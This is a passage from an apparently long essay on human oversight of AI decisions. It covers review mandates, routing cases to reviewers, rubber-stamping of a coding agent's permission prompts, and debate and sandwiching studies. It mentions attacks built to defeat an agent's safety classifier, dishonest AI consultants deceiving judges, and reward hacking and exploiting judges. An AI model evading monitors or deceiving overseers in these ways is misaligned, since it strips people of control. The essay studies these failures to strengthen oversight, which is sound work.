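| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system they can understand, interpret, override and stop | Design, instructions and tests with users | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Providers and deployers of remote biometric identification | Separate confirmation by two people with competence, training and authority | Records of both checks; face-matching tests | Applies from December 2027 |
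| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competence, training, authority and support | No set method; tests with planted errors would help | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that control personal data | Authority and competence to change the outcome | Records of reviews, overrides and appeals | In force since 2018 |
| California privacy rules | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Ability to interpret the output, actual analysis, and authority | Records of what reviewers examined and changed | Compliance from January 2027 |
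| FDA exemption | Makers of clinical software | Access to the basis for each recommendation | Information in the software and its labelling | In force; guidance revised in 2026 |
| SB 1120 | State-regulated health plans and insurers | A licence, competence in the clinical issue, and consideration of the patient's case | Licence, specialty, case notes and time spent | In force since January 2025 |

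SB 1120 comes closest to matching the reviewer to the question, partly because it covers one kind of decision in a profession that already has licences. The AI Act uses the general phrase "necessary competence", which is understandable because the Act covers everything from exam marking to border control. That wording leaves deployers, and later regulators and courts, to do most of the matching.

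### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a researcher in technology policy, argues that such laws can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 of these policies.

His first claim is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, often defer to it when it is wrong, and sometimes override it when it is right. His second claim is that if the oversight does not work, requiring it legitimises flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer every concern about a system by pointing to the person who checks it. The requirement also shifts responsibility from the agency and the vendor to the front-line employee.

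The TechDispatch describes such a case. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. These doctors would still have qualified as reviewers under a law that required only medical competence.

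The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from one of two versions of an AI system, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The TechDispatch reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests before fairness, so a mandate that relied on them to correct discrimination would have achieved little.

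Green proposes moving the burden from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public, or bodies accountable to it, would then review this justification and decide whether to allow the system. If the agency could not show that its reviewers catch errors, it could not cite their oversight as a reason to deploy the system.

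The failures Green describes are not universal. Some radiologists caught about half of the wrong advice they saw and still accepted most of the good advice, which is far better than no check. Under Green's proposal, an agency with reviewers like these could present the results as evidence. He objects to laws that rely on human review without requiring such evidence.

Another reply is to keep the mandates and improve the conditions reviewers work under. The TechDispatch agrees that oversight should not excuse a defective system, but treats a human reviewer as one safeguard among several and calls for expertise, enough time, protection for those who override the system, and regular external audits. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, goes further and argues that AI governance should institutionalise distrust of the overseers, for example through fixed terms, collective decisions and outside scrutiny.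 These proposals address Green's first claim, but an organisation that adopts only the easiest parts would still face his second.

However, the people who review an agency's justification may be no better at judging it than the duty manager was at judging the dose threshold. A city council could approve a welfare algorithm because the agency's report looked thorough. The council does have some advantages, since it reviews one system rather than thousands of cases, can take months and can hire an independent statistician. But it would have to repeat the review after major updates.

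Removing the human reviewer would leave people with no one to hear their side. A benefits claimant may know that the system has confused her with someone else, and a competent official can check that in minutes, even if he could not have spotted the error unaided. A law requiring human review after an objection is therefore easier to defend than one requiring a person to approve every output in advance, provided that claimants learn about the decision in time and can get by while they wait for the answer.

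Green wrote about governments, but a private insurer has no electorate to approve its software. A regulator could take that role by requiring evidence about the reviewers before an insurer automates its denials. For a system like PxDx, the insurer might have to show how many wrongful denials its doctors catch at their normal pace. That pace was 1.2 seconds a case, so the insurer would have had trouble showing that they caught many.

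## Deciding which cases go to which approver

Cigna's doctors would have needed thousands of extra hours to read every claim they denied. An insurer that can't pay for those hours could have its doctors read the claims where their judgment matters most, and leave the rest to less specialised staff or to the software. (Where a law such as SB 1120 reserves a decision for a clinician, the insurer can only choose which clinician.)

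AI can worsen the shortage by adding decisions faster than an organisation can add reviewers. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer whose weekly output rises from 1,000 decisions to 5,000 while its review team stays the same size. If the team could read half of the decisions before the increase, it can read only a tenth afterwards.

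### Sorting cases by rule

The simplest way to route cases is to define tiers in advance. Four factors are useful for this:

- Harm: how much would a wrong decision cost, and who would bear the cost?
- Reversibility: could someone undo the decision before it does damage?
- Uncertainty: how likely is the AI to be wrong about this case?
- Novelty: how different is the case from those on which the organisation has tested the AI?

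Harm and reversibility determine how bad a wrong approval would be, and uncertainty and novelty affect how likely one is. A proposal with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 deserves about as much attention as one with a 20% chance of causing a loss of 50, because the expected loss is 10 in both cases.

Averaging the factors can hide a serious risk. Suppose an organisation scores each factor from 1 to 5, and an AI system that has often deleted old files now proposes to delete patient records permanently. The proposal might score 5 for harm, 5 for irreversibility, 1 for uncertainty and 1 for novelty. Its average is 3, the same as for a request that scores 3 on every factor. The organisation would be safer sending a case to a reviewer whenever any single factor scores very high.

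Unfamiliar cases need their own rule because an AI system's confidence may be unreliable in them. Insurance Thought Leadership suggests setting a normal level of review and raising it after events such as a major model update, a product launch or a spike in overrides.

Dayos, a company that automates business software, used similar factors when it gave an AI agent its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the resulting tiers:

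| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the employee who asked confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem and a qualified engineer approves the fix |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live software, security or permissions | People only |

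The first tier depends on the claim that errors there are fully reversible. Dayos can cancel a mistaken password reset, but an intruder may already have read data by then. The employee who confirms an access request also wants the access, so their confirmation shows that the agent understood the request but is weak evidence that the access should be granted. Organisations that copy these tiers should check whether they can reverse the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

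### What the 2026 guidance recommends

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also require approval in other cases, such as purchases above a certain amount. A reviewer may only need to approve or reject simple access to a database, but may need to edit a complicated plan or justify a high-risk decision in writing.

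IMDA suggests that the system refuse the action by default if no approver can be reached. Under that rule, the hospital's new dose threshold would not have taken effect until a pharmacist was available.

IMDA also wants approvers to have the domain expertise to evaluate an agent's actions, and warns that people who use agents to write software may be unable to review the code. However, its list of checkpoints is mostly about when to ask a person and doesn't specify which person. IMDA advises keeping requests short and adding useful data such as a confidence score. The duty manager's screen followed both suggestions but didn't show the affected drugs.

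The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. MAS asks them to match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, risk assessments should consider how much autonomy the AI has and what happens if it performs poorly. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls, while basic policies are enough for proofreading emails.

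The guidelines take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents.

MAS has also worked with banks and technology firms on a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which covers agents that make payments, place trading orders or approve credit. According to Fintech News Singapore, it sets out how an institution can authorise an action, trigger human review and record the decision before the action happens. JPMorganChase lists "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions" among its practices for governing agents.

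Tiers also save money. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of one banking customer-service agent's variable running costs. He recommends sending cases to people according to customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. He acknowledges that no single formula can show whether a checkpoint works.

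### Choosing the smallest expected loss

A tier treats every case in it alike, and every reviewer too. *Learning to defer* is a family of algorithms that instead estimate, for each case, how likely the AI and each available reviewer are to be wrong. In a simple form, the estimates are:

```
AI alone:     loss(i, 0) = P(AI is wrong on case i) · cost(i)
Reviewer j:   loss(i, j) = P(reviewer j is wrong on case i) · cost(i) + fee(j)
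```

Here cost(i) is the loss from a mistake on case i, and fee(j) is the fee for consulting reviewer j. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) similarly adds a consultation fee to the loss from the expert's answer. If reviewers had unlimited time, each case would go to the reviewer with the smallest expected loss for that case.

When time is limited, the router has to assign the cases together. It chooses the assignments with the smallest total loss, while sending each case to exactly one decision-maker and giving no reviewer more cases than they can handle.

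Suppose a specialist has time for one of two claims and a generalist will take the other. On the first claim, the expected loss is 1 with the specialist and 2 with the generalist. On the second, it is 3 with the specialist and 9 with the generalist. The specialist is more reliable on the first claim than on the second, but giving her the first leads to a total expected loss of 10. Giving her the second reduces the total to 5, because her advantage over the generalist is larger there.

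### From one expert to a team

Rejection learning, an older method, sends people the cases the model is unsure about. Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this ignores how good the reviewers are, as Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) recount in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. If a model is 60% sure of an answer and the available reviewer would be right half the time, handing over the case makes a wrong answer more likely.

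Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a classifier to decide cases, together with a *rejector* that determines whether each case goes to a single expert instead. Ideally, training would minimise the number of mistakes made by whichever of the two decides, but that number is computationally hard to minimise. They used a substitute that is easier to minimise and showed that, with enough data, minimising it leads to the best possible rule. The substitute used by Madras and colleagues lacked this property, they showed, and their own did better in tests. One test was an image-sorting task with ten categories and a simulated expert who was perfect on some categories and guessed on the others.

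This method does not penalise the classifier during training for mistakes on cases it hands over, so it can specialise in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues consider this unsuitable for real workplaces because, when the expert is away, the classifier has to decide the cases it never learned to handle.

Verma and colleagues (2023) extended the mathematics to several experts. The best rule lets the AI decide when it is more likely to be right than every expert, and otherwise chooses the expert who is most likely to be right. Their more successful version trained the classifier and the rejector separately, and it outperformed an adaptation of Mozannar and Sontag's method, whose estimates of expert accuracy were poorly calibrated. (An estimate is well calibrated if experts rated 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time.)

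Neither version limited how many cases an expert could receive, so if one analyst were better than everyone else at everything, the rule would send that analyst every case.

Alves and colleagues, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, added workload limits and heavier penalties for some mistakes than for others. In their system, a classifier estimates the chance that a bank account application is fraudulent, a second model estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly, and a solver assigns a whole batch of applications at once.

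Tests of the system covered six fraud-review scenarios that varied the number of alerts and the cost of mistakes. In the central cost setting, a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as wrongly rejecting an honest applicant. On average, the system reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4%, and in every scenario it did about as well as the other methods or significantly better.

Alves and colleagues simulated all nine analysts in each scenario, used synthetic bank applications, and assumed that each analyst would do better than rejecting every flagged application. The 8.4% is therefore evidence about assigning competent reviewers with different strengths. A team that included people like the duty manager would need to check its reviewers' competence first.

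*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding experts can seriously reduce the accuracy of an algorithm that chooses among them, because it has to learn whom to trust as well as when to defer. The paper's remedy is to pick out one reliable expert for each case during training, which makes the problem more like deferring to a single expert.

### What a router must know about each reviewer

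For each past case, the router's training data must include the case details, who reviewed it, what they decided and the correct answer. Verma and colleagues' method originally required every expert's answer to every training case, so a team of nine analysts would all have to review each application. Alves and colleagues' method requires only one analyst's answer per case, because their second model is trained on the whole team's decisions together.

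Even so, they used about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. In the scenarios with fewer alerts, about 11% of the applications analysts reviewed were fraudulent, so each analyst's record included roughly 330 frauds. Few hospitals or insurers have that many known errors per reviewer. If a generalist has seen 20 wrong claims of a certain kind and caught six, the measured hit rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 15% and 52%.

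How an organisation assigned past cases can also skew its routing. Alves and colleagues simulated a history in which each alert went to an analyst at random. In a real office, the specialist may have handled the hardest claims for years and so have more mistakes on record than a colleague who handled the easy ones. A router without data on what made those claims hard could rate the specialist as worse.

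If reviewers will see the AI's proposal when they work, the records should also come from reviews in which people saw it. A router trained on unaided readings of the brain scans described earlier would have sent the inexperienced readers cases in which a false AI mark misled them.

An organisation without these records can start with two or three broad types of case and groups of reviewers. This is a crude version of learning to defer, but it may capture much of the benefit.

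### An example with 1,000 claims

An insurer's AI system makes 1,000 proposals, 800 about routine claims and 200 about complex ones. (All the figures are invented.) It gets 4% of the routine claims and 20% of the complex ones wrong, which makes 32 routine errors and 40 complex errors. The insurer has time for 100 reviews by specialists and 300 by generalists. Both groups catch 80% of the errors in the routine claims they review. In complex claims, specialists catch 80% and generalists 30%.

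The number of errors caught per 100 reviews is the error rate times the hit rate:

| Reviewer and type of claim | Errors caught per 100 reviews |
|---|---|
| Specialist, complex | 16 |
| Generalist, complex | 6 |
| Either, routine | 3.2 |

Suppose the insurer gives each group the same mix of claims as it receives, four routine claims for every complex one. If it instead sends complex claims to specialists until they are full, and then to generalists, the same 400 reviews catch far more errors:

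| Reviews | Proportional: claims | Proportional: errors caught | Complex first: claims | Complex first: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, complex | 20 | 3.2 | 100 | 16.0 |
| Specialist, routine | 80 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalist, complex | 60 | 3.6 | 100 | 6.0 |
| Generalist, routine | 240 | 7.7 | 200 | 6.4 |
| Total | 400 | 17.0 | 400 | 28.4 |

The insurer catches about 28 of the 72 errors rather than 17, without hiring or training anyone. Most of the gain comes from no longer giving specialists routine claims, which generalists check just as well.

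It makes sense to give generalists complex claims even though they miss 70% of the errors in them. They still catch nearly twice as many errors per review as they would on routine claims, because complex claims contain five times as many. This would change if a mistake on a routine claim cost more than about 1.9 times as much as one on a complex claim. It could also change if generalists rejected many sound complex claims, which the table doesn't include. With the losses used in the earlier gain formula and a false-alarm rate of 5% on routine claims, generalists should stay on routine claims if they would wrongly reject more than about 41% of the sound complex ones.

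The better arrangement still misses about 44 errors. Of these, 24 are in the 600 routine claims that nobody reads, and 14 are in complex claims that generalists read and approve.

### Claims that look easy

The example assumes that the insurer can tell which claims are complex. A router usually works from the same records as the AI system, so it can make the same mistake. If a patient's second illness is missing from the file, both treat the claim as routine. The AI decides it wrongly with high confidence, and the router doesn't send it to a specialist.

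Suppose the router labels 60 of the 200 complex claims as routine, and these 60 contain 24 of the 40 complex errors. The specialists are still fully occupied, but with complex claims that are less likely to contain errors. The generalists review the remaining 40 claims labelled complex and use their other 260 reviews on a random selection from the 860 labelled routine. The total caught falls from about 28 errors to about 20, and the insurer catches only about two of the 24 errors in the mislabelled claims.

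Anthropic found a related problem when outside researchers attacked the classifier that decides which of its coding agent's actions to block. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of the attacks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The attacks were designed to defeat the classifier, so the 7% doesn't measure its miss rate in ordinary use.

A random sample can reveal these errors because it does not depend on how the router labels claims. If the router labelled every claim correctly, moving 20 specialist reviews from complex claims to randomly chosen routine ones would mean the insurer caught about two fewer errors per 1,000 claims. If the router were mislabelling claims as above, those 20 reviews would include only one or two of the 60 hidden claims on average, so the insurer would have to combine the results of several batches to see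 a pattern.

### Too many cases for the same people

As a router gets better at recognising skill, it sends more work to the most skilled people. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) notes that, in many real settings, a small group of experts is the preferred choice for most cases. A workload limit stops the router from overloading them, but the remaining cases then have to wait or go to someone less skilled.

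Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with cases arriving at random and reviews averaging 15 minutes, cases wait an hour on average for a specialist who is busy 80% of the time, and nearly five hours for one who is busy 95% of the time. An organisation that needs quick answers in emergencies must therefore leave its specialists some spare time, even though this looks inefficient on an ordinary day.

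Limits also have to match the hours people work. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset for testing these algorithms, sets a separate capacity for each expert in each batch of cases and lets some experts be absent. It points out that balancing work over a month is different from balancing it every day. For example, a hospital may have enough pharmacists for October as a whole but none on a Saturday night.

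The claims example can help an insurer decide whom to hire. With one more specialist review, a specialist can take a complex claim from a generalist, who then reviews another routine claim. This catches about 0.13 more errors, compared with 0.03 for one more generalist review. A specialist review is therefore worth paying for if it costs up to about four times as much as a generalist review.

### Permission prompts and approval by habit

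Sending a case to the right approver does not help if that person has stopped reading the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts turned off.

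Anthropic says the 97% suggests that many users click without reading. As with the advisory boards that approved over 90% of major software changes, a high approval rate can't establish this by itself. Very different reviewers can produce the same rate, as these invented figures show:

| Dangerous prompts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 80% | 2.2% | 97% |
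| 1% | 3% | 3% | 97% |

A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was bad, since a user may reject a sound plan after thinking of something better. IMDA advises organisations to track how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, and treats rare overrides and fast responses as possible signs of rubber-stamping. These signs are useful reasons to investigate, but an organisation should not set a target for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound proposals.

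Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

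Developers working on their own projects may be more careful than paid testers, who had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that a classifier would replace most prompts by default. That classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison omits how often people and the classifier blocked safe commands, so it can't show which would cause less total loss.

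If hit rates fall during a session, a router should account for how many cases a reviewer has already handled. An estimate based on a fresh reviewer would overstate what a tired one catches. The workload limit should reflect when accuracy drops as well as the hours available. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is part of recent work on experts whose performance changes.

The classifier is also a kind of router. It checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest proceed. When it blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

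In the experiment, testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Having testers review every command in addition to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might catch more of the commands the classifier misses if they saw only a few prompts a day, each with a reason for the interruption. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. A company could send those requests to an engineer who runs the affected system and has not spent hours approving file edits.

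## Tools and training that change what an approver can judge

An organisation can send a case to the right approver only if it employs one who has time for it. A small hospital may have no pharmacist on duty at night, and the engineer who understood a system may have left. The organisation could instead try to improve the judgment of the people it has by giving them better tools, or by training and testing them.

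Better tools and training may narrow a skill mismatch, but they do little about a conflict of interest. A pharmacist who has promised doctors fewer interruptions still has a reason to favor decisions that reduce them, even with better tools.

### Sandwiching

*Sandwiching* tests whether a tool lets non-experts reach the verdicts of experts. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts work on the task with the model's help, and experts judge the results at the end. The tool succeeds to the extent that it closes the gap:

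```
share of gap closed = (assisted score − unaided score) / (expert score − unaided score)
```

Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early trial. Non-experts who could chat with an unreliable model answered questions from two datasets better than the model did alone, and better than they did unaided.

Improving on a plain conversation with the model has proved harder. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that compared more structured help with simply consulting a model. In the second, the researchers recruited more committed participants and let them search the internet freely. Neither study found an overall advantage for the extra help, because the model was already very accurate and left few errors for people to correct.

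Sandwiching also becomes harder as models improve, because it needs experts who are better than the model. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that experts score about 65% on the GPQA science questions, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. Researchers can still use questions with settled answers, but a hospital that must decide on a request tonight has no settled answer to check against.

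### Two experts argue before a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks one. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell, which lets each model expose the other's false claims.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) first tested this with people on both sides. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story of about 6,000 words. The judge, who could not read the story, had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine.

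The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned consultants the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The stories were fictional, so judges had almost no idea of the answer beforehand. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty.

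In consultancy, as in ordinary approval, one source makes a case and one person accepts or rejects it. Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence.

Some mistakes in debates look easy to prevent. In a third of all the mistakes, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the latest argument. An approval screen could require one more round in those cases.

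When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and argued badly for wrong answers, so judges caught it in 87% of dishonest consultancies. These results therefore make consultancy look safer than it would be with a model that lies more skillfully.

Stronger models did better a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of stories but had language models generate up to 16 versions of each argument and present the most persuasive one. Human judges scored 60% unaided, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The researchers expected people who could read the story to score at least 89%. If readers would have scored 89%, debate closed almost the whole gap between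 them and unaided judges. Even if they would have scored 100%, it closed 70% of the gap.

In tests with AI judges, they also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. An organisation that gives its approvers a single, increasingly persuasive assistant may therefore make their task harder.

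### A hidden text and a gap in skill

The judges in these experiments lacked information but had the ability to use it. Anyone who can follow a story can understand a quotation from it, so one genuine quotation may settle the question.

The duty manager in the hospital example lacks both information and skill. A debate could supply some of the information, for instance if one model quoted a warning from the hospital's drug reference about a drug the new threshold would affect. She could confirm that the quotation was genuine, but not whether the warning applied to patients with failing kidneys or whether the other model's reply made medical sense.

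In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested how much this difference matters on nine tasks, using weaker models in place of human judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, everyone had the same information, but the judge was less capable.

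Debate beat consultancy in both kinds of task. When an article was hidden from them, most judges did better with debate than alone, though giving them the article helped more. When no article was hidden, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did worse with it. So if an approver lacks a document, the organisation should first try showing it to them.

Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as an AI system does when it makes a proposal. With no opponent, the judges found wrong choices about as convincing as right ones. With an opponent, they caught wrong choices much more often (a higher hit rate) and rejected right ones slightly more often (a higher false-alarm rate). These judges were AI models, though, and people might respond differently.

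### Debate results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments tested human judges who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 non-experts to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The experiment used no hidden text, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

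| Experiment | Who argued | Consultancy: before → after | Debate: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% → 74% | about 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% → 80% | about 50% → 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Language models | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
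| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

(In the first three rows, "before" is the accuracy of judges with no help.)

Carro and colleagues' debate group improved by a statistically significant amount, but it also started with a lower score than the consultancy group. It finished only nine points above that group, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

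A final accuracy of 57.6% is also too low for many approvals. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong proposals, the hit rate is 57.6% and the false-alarm rate is 42.4%. In the earlier invented example, where 5% of 1,000 proposals are wrong, that judge's total loss would be about 615, compared with 500 for approving everything. At the 84% accuracy of the debates about stories, the loss would be 232. These figures somewhat overstate the false alarms, because the judges knew that either answer was equally likely to be right. A reviewer who knows that errors are rare would reject less often.

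Confidence helped to separate better judgments from worse ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61.3% of people who had read a debate were right, compared with 75% of the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An organisation that referred all the other cases to an expert would therefore save little of the expert's time, and a quarter of the judgments it kept would still be wrong.

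Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If a hospital asks three managers to read the same debate, it should probably collect their votes before they talk.

AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A cooperative format may work better for the weakest AI judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that having two models resolve their disagreements step by step improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% compared with debate, but made stronger judges' results about 3% worse. A human approver with little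 knowledge might also find an agreed account easier to follow, although two models can agree on a mistake.

Any of these tools may need retesting when the AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Success rates fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger, though debate had the highest rate for a given gap in ability.

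Developers can also use debate during training, which might keep the training from making a model's wrong answers more convincing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high ratings without doing the task properly. They also cite an experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

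### When explanations increase deference

A cheaper tool is a written explanation beside each AI recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested this between April and June 2024 at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for socially useful inventions. In the test, 228 evaluators decided which of 48 health projects should go to the next round. Of these evaluators, 72 were staff and reviewers with experience of the programme, and 156 were students and recent graduates.

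The evaluators judged some projects without seeing a recommendation. For others, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the project, either alone or with a written rationale. A project could fail for objective reasons, such as lacking a prototype, or subjective ones, such as not being good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreed without seeing it | Agreed after seeing it | Agreed after seeing it with a rationale |
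|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, objective reason | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail, subjective reason | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Rationales made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a project or gave an objective reason for failing it. When the reason for failing it was subjective, they increased agreement by a further 12 percentage points and affected experienced evaluators about as much as the others.

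More agreement would be welcome if the recommendations were good. There is no definitive way to check whether an invention deserves a second look, so Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with outside judges' ratings of the projects. A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help chose better projects than those without it. The rationales did not further improve the quality of the choices, and they may have led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional projects with high potential.

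Evaluators seem to have treated the coherence of GPT-4's rationales as a sign of quality, although the rationales were not a record of how GPT-4 reached its recommendations. The evaluators had two and a half minutes per project, which left little time to compare a rationale with the application.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation is more useful when it helps the approver check the proposal. In the earlier invented example, 5% of proposals are wrong and each wrong approval costs 10, so approving a proposal unread costs 0.5 on average. If a full check costs 1 in staff time, skipping it is reasonable. If the screen links directly to the relevant evidence and the cost of checking falls to 0.2, the check is worthwhile, assuming it finds the errors.

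*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate when they checked facts in AI outputs, but showing its explanation, confidence and verdict led them to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust. With this display, people still had to reach their own verdict but no longer had to find the sources.

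This may also be why rationales had different effects at MIT Solve. An evaluator can check the application for a prototype, but no passage in it shows whether a project is good enough. When a rationale gave an objective reason for failing a project, evaluators who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule it. This is only a correlation, and evaluators who already disagreed may have gone looking for reasons.

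Making a check faster mainly helps people who could already do it. For the dose request, a list of the affected drugs, each linked to its entry in the drug reference, would save a pharmacist perhaps an hour of searching. It would help the duty manager less, because she could open every link and still not know which entries mattered. A paragraph on why 125% is safe would mainly help to persuade her.

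The hospital could test its own screens by giving pharmacists the same requests, some of them faulty, with and without an explanation. If the explanation leads pharmacists to reject fewer faulty requests and also fewer sound ones, it is probably just making them more willing to approve.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by adding proposals with known errors to their normal queue. Telling reviewers the results soon after each decision also gives them the feedback that passport staff lacked.

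Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that people become harder and more expensive to motivate as AI failures become rarer. Suppose an employer pays reviewers a bonus for each error they catch. If errors fall from one in 20 cases to one in 1,000, the bonus must be 50 times as large to keep the expected reward per case the same. If real errors occur in 1% of cases and the employer plants errors in another 2%, reviewers have three times as many errors to find.

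Whether this works in practice is less certain. The HBS AI Institute has published an interview with a researcher who plans to test whether a modest number of planted errors keeps people vigilant without reducing efficiency or trust too much, but the interview includes no results.

If a reviewer approves a proposal containing a planted error, the software must stop the proposal from taking effect. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not which cases contain them. The errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, which the organisation can collect from audits and appeals. The programmers who reviewed AI-written code in the earlier experiment would have done well on a test of common coding mistakes, but they missed many of the faults that the trained model produced.

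### How many planted errors are enough

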